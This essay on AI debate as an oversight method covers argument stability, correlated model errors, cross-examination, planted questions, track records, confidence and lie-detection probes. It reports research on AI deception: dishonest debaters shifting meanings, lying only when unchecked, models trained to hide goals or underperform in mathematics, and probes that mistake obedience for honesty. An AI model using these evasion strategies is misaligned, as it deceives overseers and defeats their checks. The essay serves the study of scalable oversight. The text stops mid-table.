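If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require this bound to hold for every ε and every combination of mistakes, including mistakes that are independent, that always occur together, or that occur where they do the most damage.

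Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 of them do. Overturning this conclusion takes at least 17 mistakes among the 66, which would leave only 49 supporting studies. If 17 of the 66 are picked at random and all of those are wrong, the conclusion always changes, although each study is wrong only 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. No lower error rate per study could always change the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

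*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contrasts this with a claim that 50 papers out of 99 support a conclusion. One mistake among the 50 would overturn the claim, and if the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, each paper has only a 2% chance of containing it. So ρ is 50. In a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, ρ is the number of steps.

| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that checking one supporting claim at random exposes a lie |
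|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support a drug | 17 | about 4 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| A chain of 20 steps | 1 | 20 | at least 5% |

Now suppose an honest debater knows each subclaim only by a hunch that is right 96% of the time, the lower of the two probabilities at the disputed leaf in the physics debates. If the hunches fail independently, all 20 steps of the chain hold only about 44% of the time. In the 50-to-49 case, there is a 40% chance that the true majority is on the other side, even though mistakes in the two directions partly cancel. For the drug, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below one in 100 million. Even if the mistakes are not independent and coincide in the worst possible way, that chance is at most about 16%.

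The last column of the table shows how well random checks would expose a liar. A check would find a false claim 4% of the time if the debater is honest but has imperfect hunches, and at least 26% of the time if the debater is lying about the drug, so a few checks can tell the two apart. In the 50-to-49 argument, a check would catch a liar with a single false claim only 2% of the time, which is below the honest debater's 4%. In the chain, it would catch the liar 5% of the time, barely above the honest rate. Fallible hunches could therefore serve as evidence about the drug, but not in the other two arguments.

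### Checking an argument by sampling it

These checks assume that somebody can find out whether the chosen claim is true. The protocol that Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, does this by continuing the debate on that claim:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. If these answers don't imply her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
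3. Bob calculates ρ for the argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses for relying on an argument that is too sensitive to small errors.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

The calculation in step 3 also gives each subclaim a weight, which Bob can use to draw one at random. Any set of mistakes large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to ρ, the smallest total that meets this condition. If Bob draws subclaims in proportion to their weights, he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ whenever Alice's claim is false. In the drug example, each of the 66 supporting studies has a weight of 1/17 and the others have a weight of 0. Bob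 doesn't need to know anything about the drug or suspect any particular study.

Bob catches a lie only if this draw selects it in every round, which happens with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are three rounds, and ρ is 4. Bob catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average, whereas the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree. In this protocol she answers 297 subclaims per debate.

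The chance of catching the lie in 64 debates is only about 63%, and raising it to 99% takes 293 debates. If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice wins all 293. But if the judge gets one answer in 100 wrong, even an honest Alice will probably lose at least once, so a single loss can't prove that she lied. The judge would have to look at how often Alice loses, which is 1% of the time if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she is not.

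The ρᵈ limit proved by Li and colleagues means that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Suppose that every split has a ρ of at least 4, and that each claim at the bottom needs a separate judgement. For any method of asking m questions, some set of mistakes reverses the conclusion, yet the method detects it with probability at most m/ρᵈ. With three rounds, a checker therefore needs at least 58 answers to be right 95% of the time. This count includes Bob's questions to the black box as well as the judge's, and it holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree.

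The proof works because the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another, so a liar can hide mistakes wherever the checker is least likely to look. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Classical results on interactive proofs go much further by using the internal structure of the computation they check. Doing the same for human judgement would mean reading the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. *How to Avoid Debate*, for example, covers oracles whose answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but people's opinions of drug studies have no obvious pattern of this kind.

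Alice still has to explain any hunch Bob draws, breaking it down until a person can judge it. But if her argument is stable, she can drop some of her hunches. If she has no argument for five of the 66 studies, she can mark them as not supporting the drug, and Bob will never draw them. This raises ρ from 3.9 to 5.1, which is allowed if the agreed limit is a little above 5. In the 50-to-49 argument, she would lose the majority if she gave up even one paper.

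### Counting hunches that nobody can check

If nobody can break the hunches down at all, the judge can't check a sample and can only count them. The majority of nine independent judgements, each right 70% of the time, is right about 90% of the time. If the nine always fail together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judgement.

A majority vote of nine judgements can even be less reliable than a single judgement. Suppose that all nine are right 46% of the time, and that the other 54% of the time exactly five of them, chosen at random, are wrong. Each judgement is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 46% of the time.

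Stability doesn't prevent this, even though its definition allows for every kind of dependence. When all nine judgements agree, ρ is 9/5, because five mistakes would overturn the majority. With an error rate of 30%, the bound on the probability of a wrong conclusion is 1.8 × 30%, the same 54%. Stability protects a conclusion when each subclaim is very unlikely to be wrong, but hunches that are wrong 30% of the time also need to be independent.

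In self-play, both debaters' hunches come from the same training, so we should expect the debaters to share some mistakes. Researchers have measured these shared mistakes in several ways.

### How often do AI models make the same mistake?

The simplest way to get more judgements is to ask the same model again. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had models answer each problem eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Answers without written reasoning are the closest thing in the study to intuitive claims.

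On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. They actually matched 61% to 65% of the time without written reasoning, depending on model size, and 74% to 77% of the time with it. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the wrong answers that remained were harder to outvote.

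Other studies found the same pattern in different models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared models' wrong answers to trivia questions with three further answers from the same model. All three supported the error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet. These samples are tiny, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on some science questions, every run in every separate set gave the same wrong answer. Part of that agreement depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers shuffled them, one model's majority answer went from being right 50% of the time to 29%, though with only 48 questions the size of the drop is uncertain.

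Using different models helps, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was right 64% to 72% of the time, so this is close to a real version of the nine judgements above. The majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently, but it was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

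A standard formula from survey statistics turns such results into a number of independent votes. If n judgements have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means that one judgement's errors don't help to predict another's and 1 means that they always err together, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same kinds of questions are equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

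More capable models don't seem to solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three models count as 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

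Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, of about 0.07, between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five of the smaller models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three frontier models alone. This is a bad sign for debate, where the hunches of interest are those only the strongest model has. A much weaker model may be independent because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

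Judgements with the same average correlation can also differ in how often they all fail together. If three judgements are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, all three may be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gives a general proof that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have got those problems right. Their pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

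These experiments mostly compare several answers to the same question, while the drug argument would rely on one model's hunches about 66 different studies. Those hunches might share fewer mistakes, but I would not count on it, because some errors come from a general bias. In Kohli's experiment, "contradiction" was the right label for only a sixth of all questions, but it made up about half of the wrong labels on questions that all nine models got wrong. A model biased towards trusting large studies could likewise be wrong about dozens of them for the same reason. Alice chooses the subclaims, so if she is dishonest, she can pick ones where she expects the model's bias to favour her side.

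### Could a judge tell?

An opponent can help the judge check ordinary evidence. If two of the 66 studies used the same patients, Bob can say so, and the judge can look it up. The judge can't check a hunch this way, because it doesn't come with a list of sources.

People are poor at judging whether pieces of evidence are independent, even when the sources are available. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that several reports had drawn from a single source as in one that rested on independent sources. AI judges may do a little better in the easiest case, exact repetition, which *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount. But the paper also concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about where each piece came from and how the pieces depend on one another,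 which a debater with only a hunch can't supply.

The judge also can't tell from the agreement between nine hunches whether they are all correct or all share the same mistake. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) proves that comparing systems' outputs with one another reveals nothing about an error they all share, because the error cancels out of every comparison.

Contradictions offer a partial way around this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, we can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they look just like two models that are right. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims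 that two models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% of these claims false. The check works worst on models that have learned to answer consistently, which is what training would teach a debater if contradictions lost debates.

Gorbett and colleagues then tried to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct claim that both models accepted, their detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On kinds of questions it hadn't trained on, this fell to 64–66%. Such a detector might help a judge decide which claims to look at first, but it is far too inaccurate to certify that a set of hunches is independent.

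Pairing models from different families, as is commonly advised, reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it didn't fall at all with another method of reading the models' internal activity. How often both models are wrong depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If two hunches are each wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time when they are independent and about 17% of the time at a correlation of 0.39. Making both hunches more accurate can therefore help more than making them less correlated.

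Measuring dependence properly requires questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of them to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. In a debate, this would show how many independent votes a model's hunches should count as on questions like those in the set. The estimate would be of little use on a new subject, so a dishonest debater would have good reason to move the argument to one.

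## Can questioning or a track record vouch for an intuition?

A judge who can't check a hunch may still be able to test the debater who has it. Courts and laypeople face the same problem with human experts who can't explain how they reached an opinion.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered expert opinions that went well beyond their evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after very large doses. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It ruled that judges may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, though they don't have to. A judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

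In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, formal appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Most of these are missing or useless for an intuitive claim in a debate, because there is no argument, other AI models tend to share the same mistakes, and both debaters are biased by wanting to win. That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence.

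Some expert claims become checkable later, so a novice can judge an expert's track record by counting how many turn out right, even in a subject the novice doesn't understand. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will happen on a certain day, but on that day anyone can look up and see whether it does.

### Questioning copies of a debater

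Lawyers can also cross-examine an expert. With AI debaters, the opponent can question several copies of the same witness without showing any copy the others' answers.

Barnes and colleagues introduced this rule because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and the debater switched between the two depending on which step was challenged.

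Under the rule, the opponent picks an earlier statement and asks a question of up to 200 characters about it. A copy of the debater, restored to the moment it wrote that statement, has to answer without knowing what happened next. The opponent can ask the question around ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies say that the displacement is that of the ice alone, it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If they include the air, the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower is false, because the air escapes. If they disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

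A context-free copy is a stricter version that sees none of the debate, so it can't fit its answer to the argument. Barnes and colleagues prove that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Cross-examination can expose an invented hunch. Suppose the author of the faulty software change claims to just know how the outside library behaves. The reviewer asks ten copies of the author what the library returns for an empty list. If each copy picks one of two answers at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512.

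But copies of one model tend to find the same invention plausible. If each copy gives the most plausible answer 95% of the time, all ten agree about 60% of the time. An honest debater's copies would agree just as often if each slipped 5% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, an opponent who could choose which answers to show would find a contradiction. So the judge needs to know how many copies answered and how many of them agreed.

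If every copy tells the same lie, the lie passes the test. In the iceberg debate, consistent answers still helped the honest side, because they gave an argument with several steps a fixed meaning, under which one step was false. But an intuitive claim has no steps to attack. If all ten copies say that the library returns zero, the reviewer gains only a more precise claim to deny, which is useful only if someone can run the library and check the result.

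A debater can also avoid committing to an answer. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues propose that if a debater's copy won't say whether a claim is true, the debater shouldn't be able to use that claim later. This works for ordinary claims. But when the claim is a hunch, the copy can commit to it and refuse only the details, saying, as an honest expert might, that it recognises the pattern but can't describe it.

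The rule also gives debaters a strange incentive to be unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with their own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one partner leaving the room before the debate starts. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner is shown only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question as Bob. Alice wins if her own partner can tell which answer is Bob's. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this, and a commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning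 should issue a challenge straight away.

Copies also have to answer in isolation. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had teams of ten copies of a small language model solve problems and then read one another's reasoning. In the worst case, the copies adopted the team's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Agreement reached that way isn't evidence that the copies started with the same belief.

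### Reading the opponent's internal states

A debater that can see its opponent's internal computations doesn't need to trap it with questions. The 2018 debate proposal suggests giving each debater the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. Training would treat these numbers as fixed so that neither debater could learn to produce activations that manipulate the other.

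This would let Bob discover that Alice had invented her hunch about the library, but he couldn't prove it to the judge, who can't read activations and would have only Bob's word for what he saw.

Shared activations are more useful for keeping the debaters equally informed. Irving says this kind of debate requires each debater to know what the other knows. He thinks Alice can't hide anything from Bob if they are similar models and Bob can see either her thoughts or the context she works from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways Bob can't follow. Cross-examination also requires the debaters to be equally informed. In Barnes and colleagues' proof, the honest debater knows how the opponent's copies will answer, and so which question will expose them. Equal knowledge helps an honest opponent recognise a lie, but not a mistake that both debaters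 share.

### Planted questions

Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a way to turn Bob's suspicion into something that the judge can see. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, they propose that Bob make up a question similar to the one in dispute, but with an answer that he secretly knows, and put it to a context-free copy of Alice. They call the secret a trapdoor. The debate then runs as follows:

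1. Alice writes out an argument, some steps of which rely on what she has learned and can't easily explain.
2. Bob either points to a step that he thinks is wrong, as in ordinary recursive debate, or plants a question of the same kind.
3. If he plants a question and the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate on the planted question and use his secret to win.
4. If the copy gets it right, Bob has to point to a step in Alice's argument after all.

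This defeats the argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. Bob chooses two secret primes and multiplies them, so he doesn't have to find the false claim among Alice's intervals. With small numbers, he might choose 101 and 103, which give 10,403, and ask the copy whether 10,403 has a prime factor between 90 and 102. The real primes would be hundreds of digits long, so the copy couldn't factor their product either. If it says no, as Alice did about every interval, Bob reveals 101 and the judge checks that it divides 10,403. If the copy tended to say yes, Bob could instead ask about an interval that contains neither prime.

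Bob has shown that Alice can't do something her argument requires, though he still doesn't know which of her original claims is false. A judge would like to know whether any debater who says "I just know this" can do what their argument requires, and the planted question tests this without asking how the debater knows.

The method works only if Bob can make questions with secret answers and the copy can't tell them from real ones. For example, if Bob picked his primes carelessly, the copy might detect that the product was unusual and change its behaviour.

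Brown-Cohen and Irving found a problem for which Bob can't make questions with known answers. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of digits so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The task is to take a given random text and find a second text such that hashing the two together produces a required output, such as all zeros. To plant a question, Bob would need a random-looking text and its solution, but finding even one such pair is infeasible. Making a question with a known answer is no easier for him than solving a real one, although he could check a solution instantly.

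Planting becomes easy again if the question also specifies which output to reach. Bob can then choose both texts at random, hash them, and use the result as the target. The target looks random to someone who hasn't seen the second text. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob's freedom to choose the output makes the difference. The same freedom lets people hide a known solution in other puzzles, for example by adding a group of mutual friends to a random social network and asking someone to find it.

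They also tried to find a condition that would guarantee that Bob can always plant a question. In one attempt, Bob picks a question and a possible answer at random. If the answer is right, he asks that question. If it is wrong, he asks the opposite question, which it answers correctly. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. For example, it is easy to find a route through a network that is shorter than a given length, but finding a longer one that never visits the same point twice is intractable. An honest debater who could answer every question in the original debate would therefore fail such a test.

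A reader of the post raised a more basic objection: the copy could answer "I don't know", since it has no access to Bob's secret factors and would notice that it doesn't know them. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that repeated answers of "I don't know" would count against Alice only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the real one, and that they didn't know how to formalise that similarity usefully. They added that a different protocol with better properties was coming, and the following year they published prover-estimator debate.

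In the factoring example, "I don't know" looks damaging because Alice claims to know the same thing about a million intervals. It is much weaker evidence against many real hunches. A doctor may be sure about one patient and have no opinion about another whose symptoms look similar on paper. Treating "I don't know" as a failure would therefore also fail honest experts with narrow knowledge, but if the judge ignores it, every dishonest debater will say it to avoid being tested.

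Planted questions could probably test some practical intuitions. To test a reviewer who senses that a software change will fail under heavy use, the author could take similar programs, put a fault into some of them, run them all, and ask context-free copies of the reviewer which ones failed. This would work only if the copies couldn't tell that a fault was artificial. Nobody can build a realistic case with a known outcome for a prediction about a plan's distant effects, so the nearest substitute is an old prediction whose outcome is now known.

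### Track records

A track record turns such old predictions into a score. If a model's hunches about a certain kind of question have been right 90% of the time, the judge has a reason to give weight to the next one. But three features of AI debate make the score less useful to the judge than it would be to Goldman's novice.

The novice compares two people with separate track records, but in self-play both debaters are the same model and share one record. Even an excellent record supports both sides equally when they assert opposite things. The record can help only if the judge finds out what the model thinks when it isn't defending a side, for example by asking a context-free copy.

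A debater can also build up a good record on purpose by telling the truth whenever someone is likely to check and lying about everything else. Its score on checkable questions is then the same as that of a debater who never lies. To tell the two apart, the judge has to check answers that the debater thought nobody would check. The judge can do this for a prediction that happens to be settled the next year, or for a question that looks hopeless but has a known answer, but not for questions that nobody can ever settle.

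Even surprise checks catch only frequent lying, because honest hunches are sometimes wrong too. Suppose an honest debater is right 95% of the time, and a dishonest one lies just often enough to be right 90% of the time. The judge would need to check about 180 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest debater. If a debater lies only once, on the question that matters most, the judge can't distinguish its record from an honest debater's.

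Even if nobody lies, a score from past questions applies to a new question only if the new one is similar enough, and someone has to argue that it is. Joiner's experts had real data about mice but no reason to apply it to an electrician. A model with a record of accurate forecasts about next month's software failures needs the same kind of argument before that record can support its predictions about the effects of a new technology in ten years.

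The most promising use of track records is still to ask context-free copies and weight their answers by a measured record. A copy doesn't know which side its answer will help, so it can't favour that side. But debaters in the original game choose their own answers, so if copies' hunches count as evidence, a debater can win by defending whatever the copies will say, true or not. Training on the debates alone would then reward debaters and copies for agreeing, and only the questions with known answers would reward the copies for being right.

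### Stated confidence

A track record gives a single number for a whole class of questions. A debater's stated confidence might separate its good hunches from its bad ones within that class, if the debater is confident for the right reasons.

Researchers measure both the calibration and the discrimination of a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can be calibrated without discriminating at all. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between two of its intuitions.

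*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private, four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each of their answers was right. Models were scored by the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always saying "25%" scores 0.1875. The best results are encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, and Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher confidence. But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst, scored 0.367 and mostly said either about 25% or more than 80%.

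Some of those questions were arithmetic, which a model can check for itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closer to testing hunches, because six models had to match pieces of writing to authors of different ages. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88 out of 100. A reader could not have used the stated confidence to tell whether an answer was right, though it would have helped them guess which model had answered.

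Other recent models show a similar pattern on factual questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence for 167 wrong answers, and it was above 80 for 120 of them. The right answers may have received even higher confidence, so these numbers could still help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90.

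A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave them and as high as 60% when the model did. A judge who wants a model's real opinion of a hunch should therefore show the hunch, as somebody else's claim, to a copy of the model that has none of the earlier context.

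Debating seems to make the problem worse. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models take part in three-round policy debates. After each speech, each model gave a private estimate of its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%.

| Debate | Average confidence after first speech | After last speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
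|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told their chances are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies that see each other's numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Hearing the other side's case should lower a debater's confidence about as often as it raises it. Here the models' average confidence rose in every version, even when they knew they faced an equal opponent. Asking them to think about how they might lose cut the rise to about three points.

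These numbers measure confidence in winning, not confidence that a claim is true, and the policy questions had no agreed right answers. Prasad and Nguyen instructed the models to win but didn't train them on the results, and the other studies of stated confidence described here didn't train models on results either. So the experiments show how unreliable confidence is before training has rewarded models for exaggerating it.

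Some evidence suggests that exaggeration would help a debater. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and both tended to be more persuaded by more confident arguments, though perhaps because those arguments were better. A judge also can't rely on insincere arguments being weaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models persuade better when they believe their side, but that their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality.

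### Looking for lies inside the model

A model's activations might reveal whether it believes what it says, even if its words don't. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. A judge who trusted a probe wouldn't have to rely on Bob's account of what he had seen inside Alice, and could catch a lie even if every copy of the model told it consistently.

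To test a probe, researchers need statements they know are lies. The easy way to get them is to tell a model to lie, as Cooney, Africa and Irving did in *Did you lie?* (2026) with 31 models and four detection methods. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming in mathematics. To check that the gender belief was real, they asked for translations into French, where a sentence may need a feminine or masculine ending.

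Two kinds of probe and a method based on answers to unrelated questions all did well at detecting lies that the researchers had prompted models to tell. Their typical balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest statements, was 81% to 85%. When the researchers trained the same models to hide something, accuracy on the resulting lies fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A fourth method, in which another model read the written reasoning, reached 82% on these lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

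A larger training set has since improved the probes' accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 conversations. Some of the probes combined information from many layers of the network and many words of the text. The best design was tested on eight models, seven with hidden behaviours from the earlier study and one with a new behaviour. Given a true and a false denial of a hidden goal, the probe picked out the false one between 90% and 99.7% of the time for five of the models. The figures were 81% and 83% for the two models with gender secrets, and 63% for the mathematics model.

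Part of the improvement may come from clearer test cases, since Hollinsworth and colleagues also used written reasoning to select the lies. A much simpler method did just as well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting the lie and to denying it. Half the models scored above 91% with this method, so much of what the probe found could also be detected from the probabilities of the models' answers.

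In another experiment, closer to a debate, they chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the probe distinguished almost perfectly between answers the model believed and answers it had switched to because of the hint. A debater under pressure to defend a false answer is in a similar position, although it would have been trained to do so.

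A probe can succeed on such tests by detecting something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight probes from earlier work, and every one failed at least one check. In the most revealing check, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One reply, "(13)", had the right sum but the wrong brackets, while another, "[11]", had the right brackets but the wrong sum. Seven of the eight probes rated replies like the second as more truthful, because they had learned to detect whether the model followed instructions. The eighth passed this check but scored far below chance on another.

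A probe that confuses obedience with honesty is particularly bad for debate. In experiments, a debater assigned to defend a false answer is following its instructions when it lies, so the probe would classify the lie as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the obedient answer was false, and it passed all their checks. They expect that there are other confusions not yet found.

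It is also unclear whose beliefs a probe should look for. One model in *Telling FIBS* secretly promoted a cloud computing company to business customers but behaved normally towards free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, may not have believed that it had the goal. A debater might likewise believe its side while arguing for it, and a probe would then find no lie.

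Even if these problems were solved and a probe could identify every lie, it couldn't tell the judge whether a sincere hunch was correct. As Hollinsworth and colleagues say, a probe is only as accurate as the model's own belief. If a model's hunches on some subject are right 70% of the time, a judge who uses a perfect probe to find the side that believes its claim will also be right 70% of the time. If the probe instead catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, a judge who starts undecided and sees one claim pass should be 63% confident in it. The judge can learn the 70% figure only from a track record on similar questions, so the judge needs both the probe and the track record.

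Like any test of honesty, a probe has to hold up against debaters trained to pass it. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models to evade their detectors. Developers could keep the probe out of training and use it only to inspect the finished model. Debaters would then have no incentive to fool the probe, but it would not stop a liar from winning during training by saying "I just know this".

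## Can an intuition be rewritten as something a judge can read?

Questioning, track records and probes test the debater but don't explain the hunch. Another approach is to write down the pattern behind the hunch so that people can examine it and use it themselves. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a way to search for such patterns, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explained a simpler version. In the discussion beneath Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes describes the approach as an attempt to cover the knowledge a model gains by finding patterns in data, which debate handles badly.

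Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Nothing in the labelled photos would reveal the mistake. But people who know about dogs would find the snow rule silly, even if they had never heard of huskies.

### Searching for a rule that people can use

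Imitative generalisation uses that sense of what is silly:

1. A search procedure proposes a hypothesis, z, such as a written guide to dog breeds.
2. People judge how plausible z is before they look at any data.
3. Taking z as true, people say how likely each possible label is for the known examples.
4. The search looks for the z that does best on both counts.
5. People use that z to label a sample of new examples. A model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

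A search would need far too many judgements for people to make them all, so models would learn to imitate people in steps 2 and 3 as well. The score of a hypothesis is

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is the probability people give z in advance. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to y, the correct label of example x, if z is true, and the sum covers all known examples. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so the hypothesis with the highest score is the most probable one given the data.

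Suppose there are 100 photos, 50 of huskies on snow and 50 of other breeds on grass. The priors and probabilities below are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Log prior | Probability given to each correct label | Sum of logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the lower half is white, it is a husky | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 99% | −1.0 | −12.5 |
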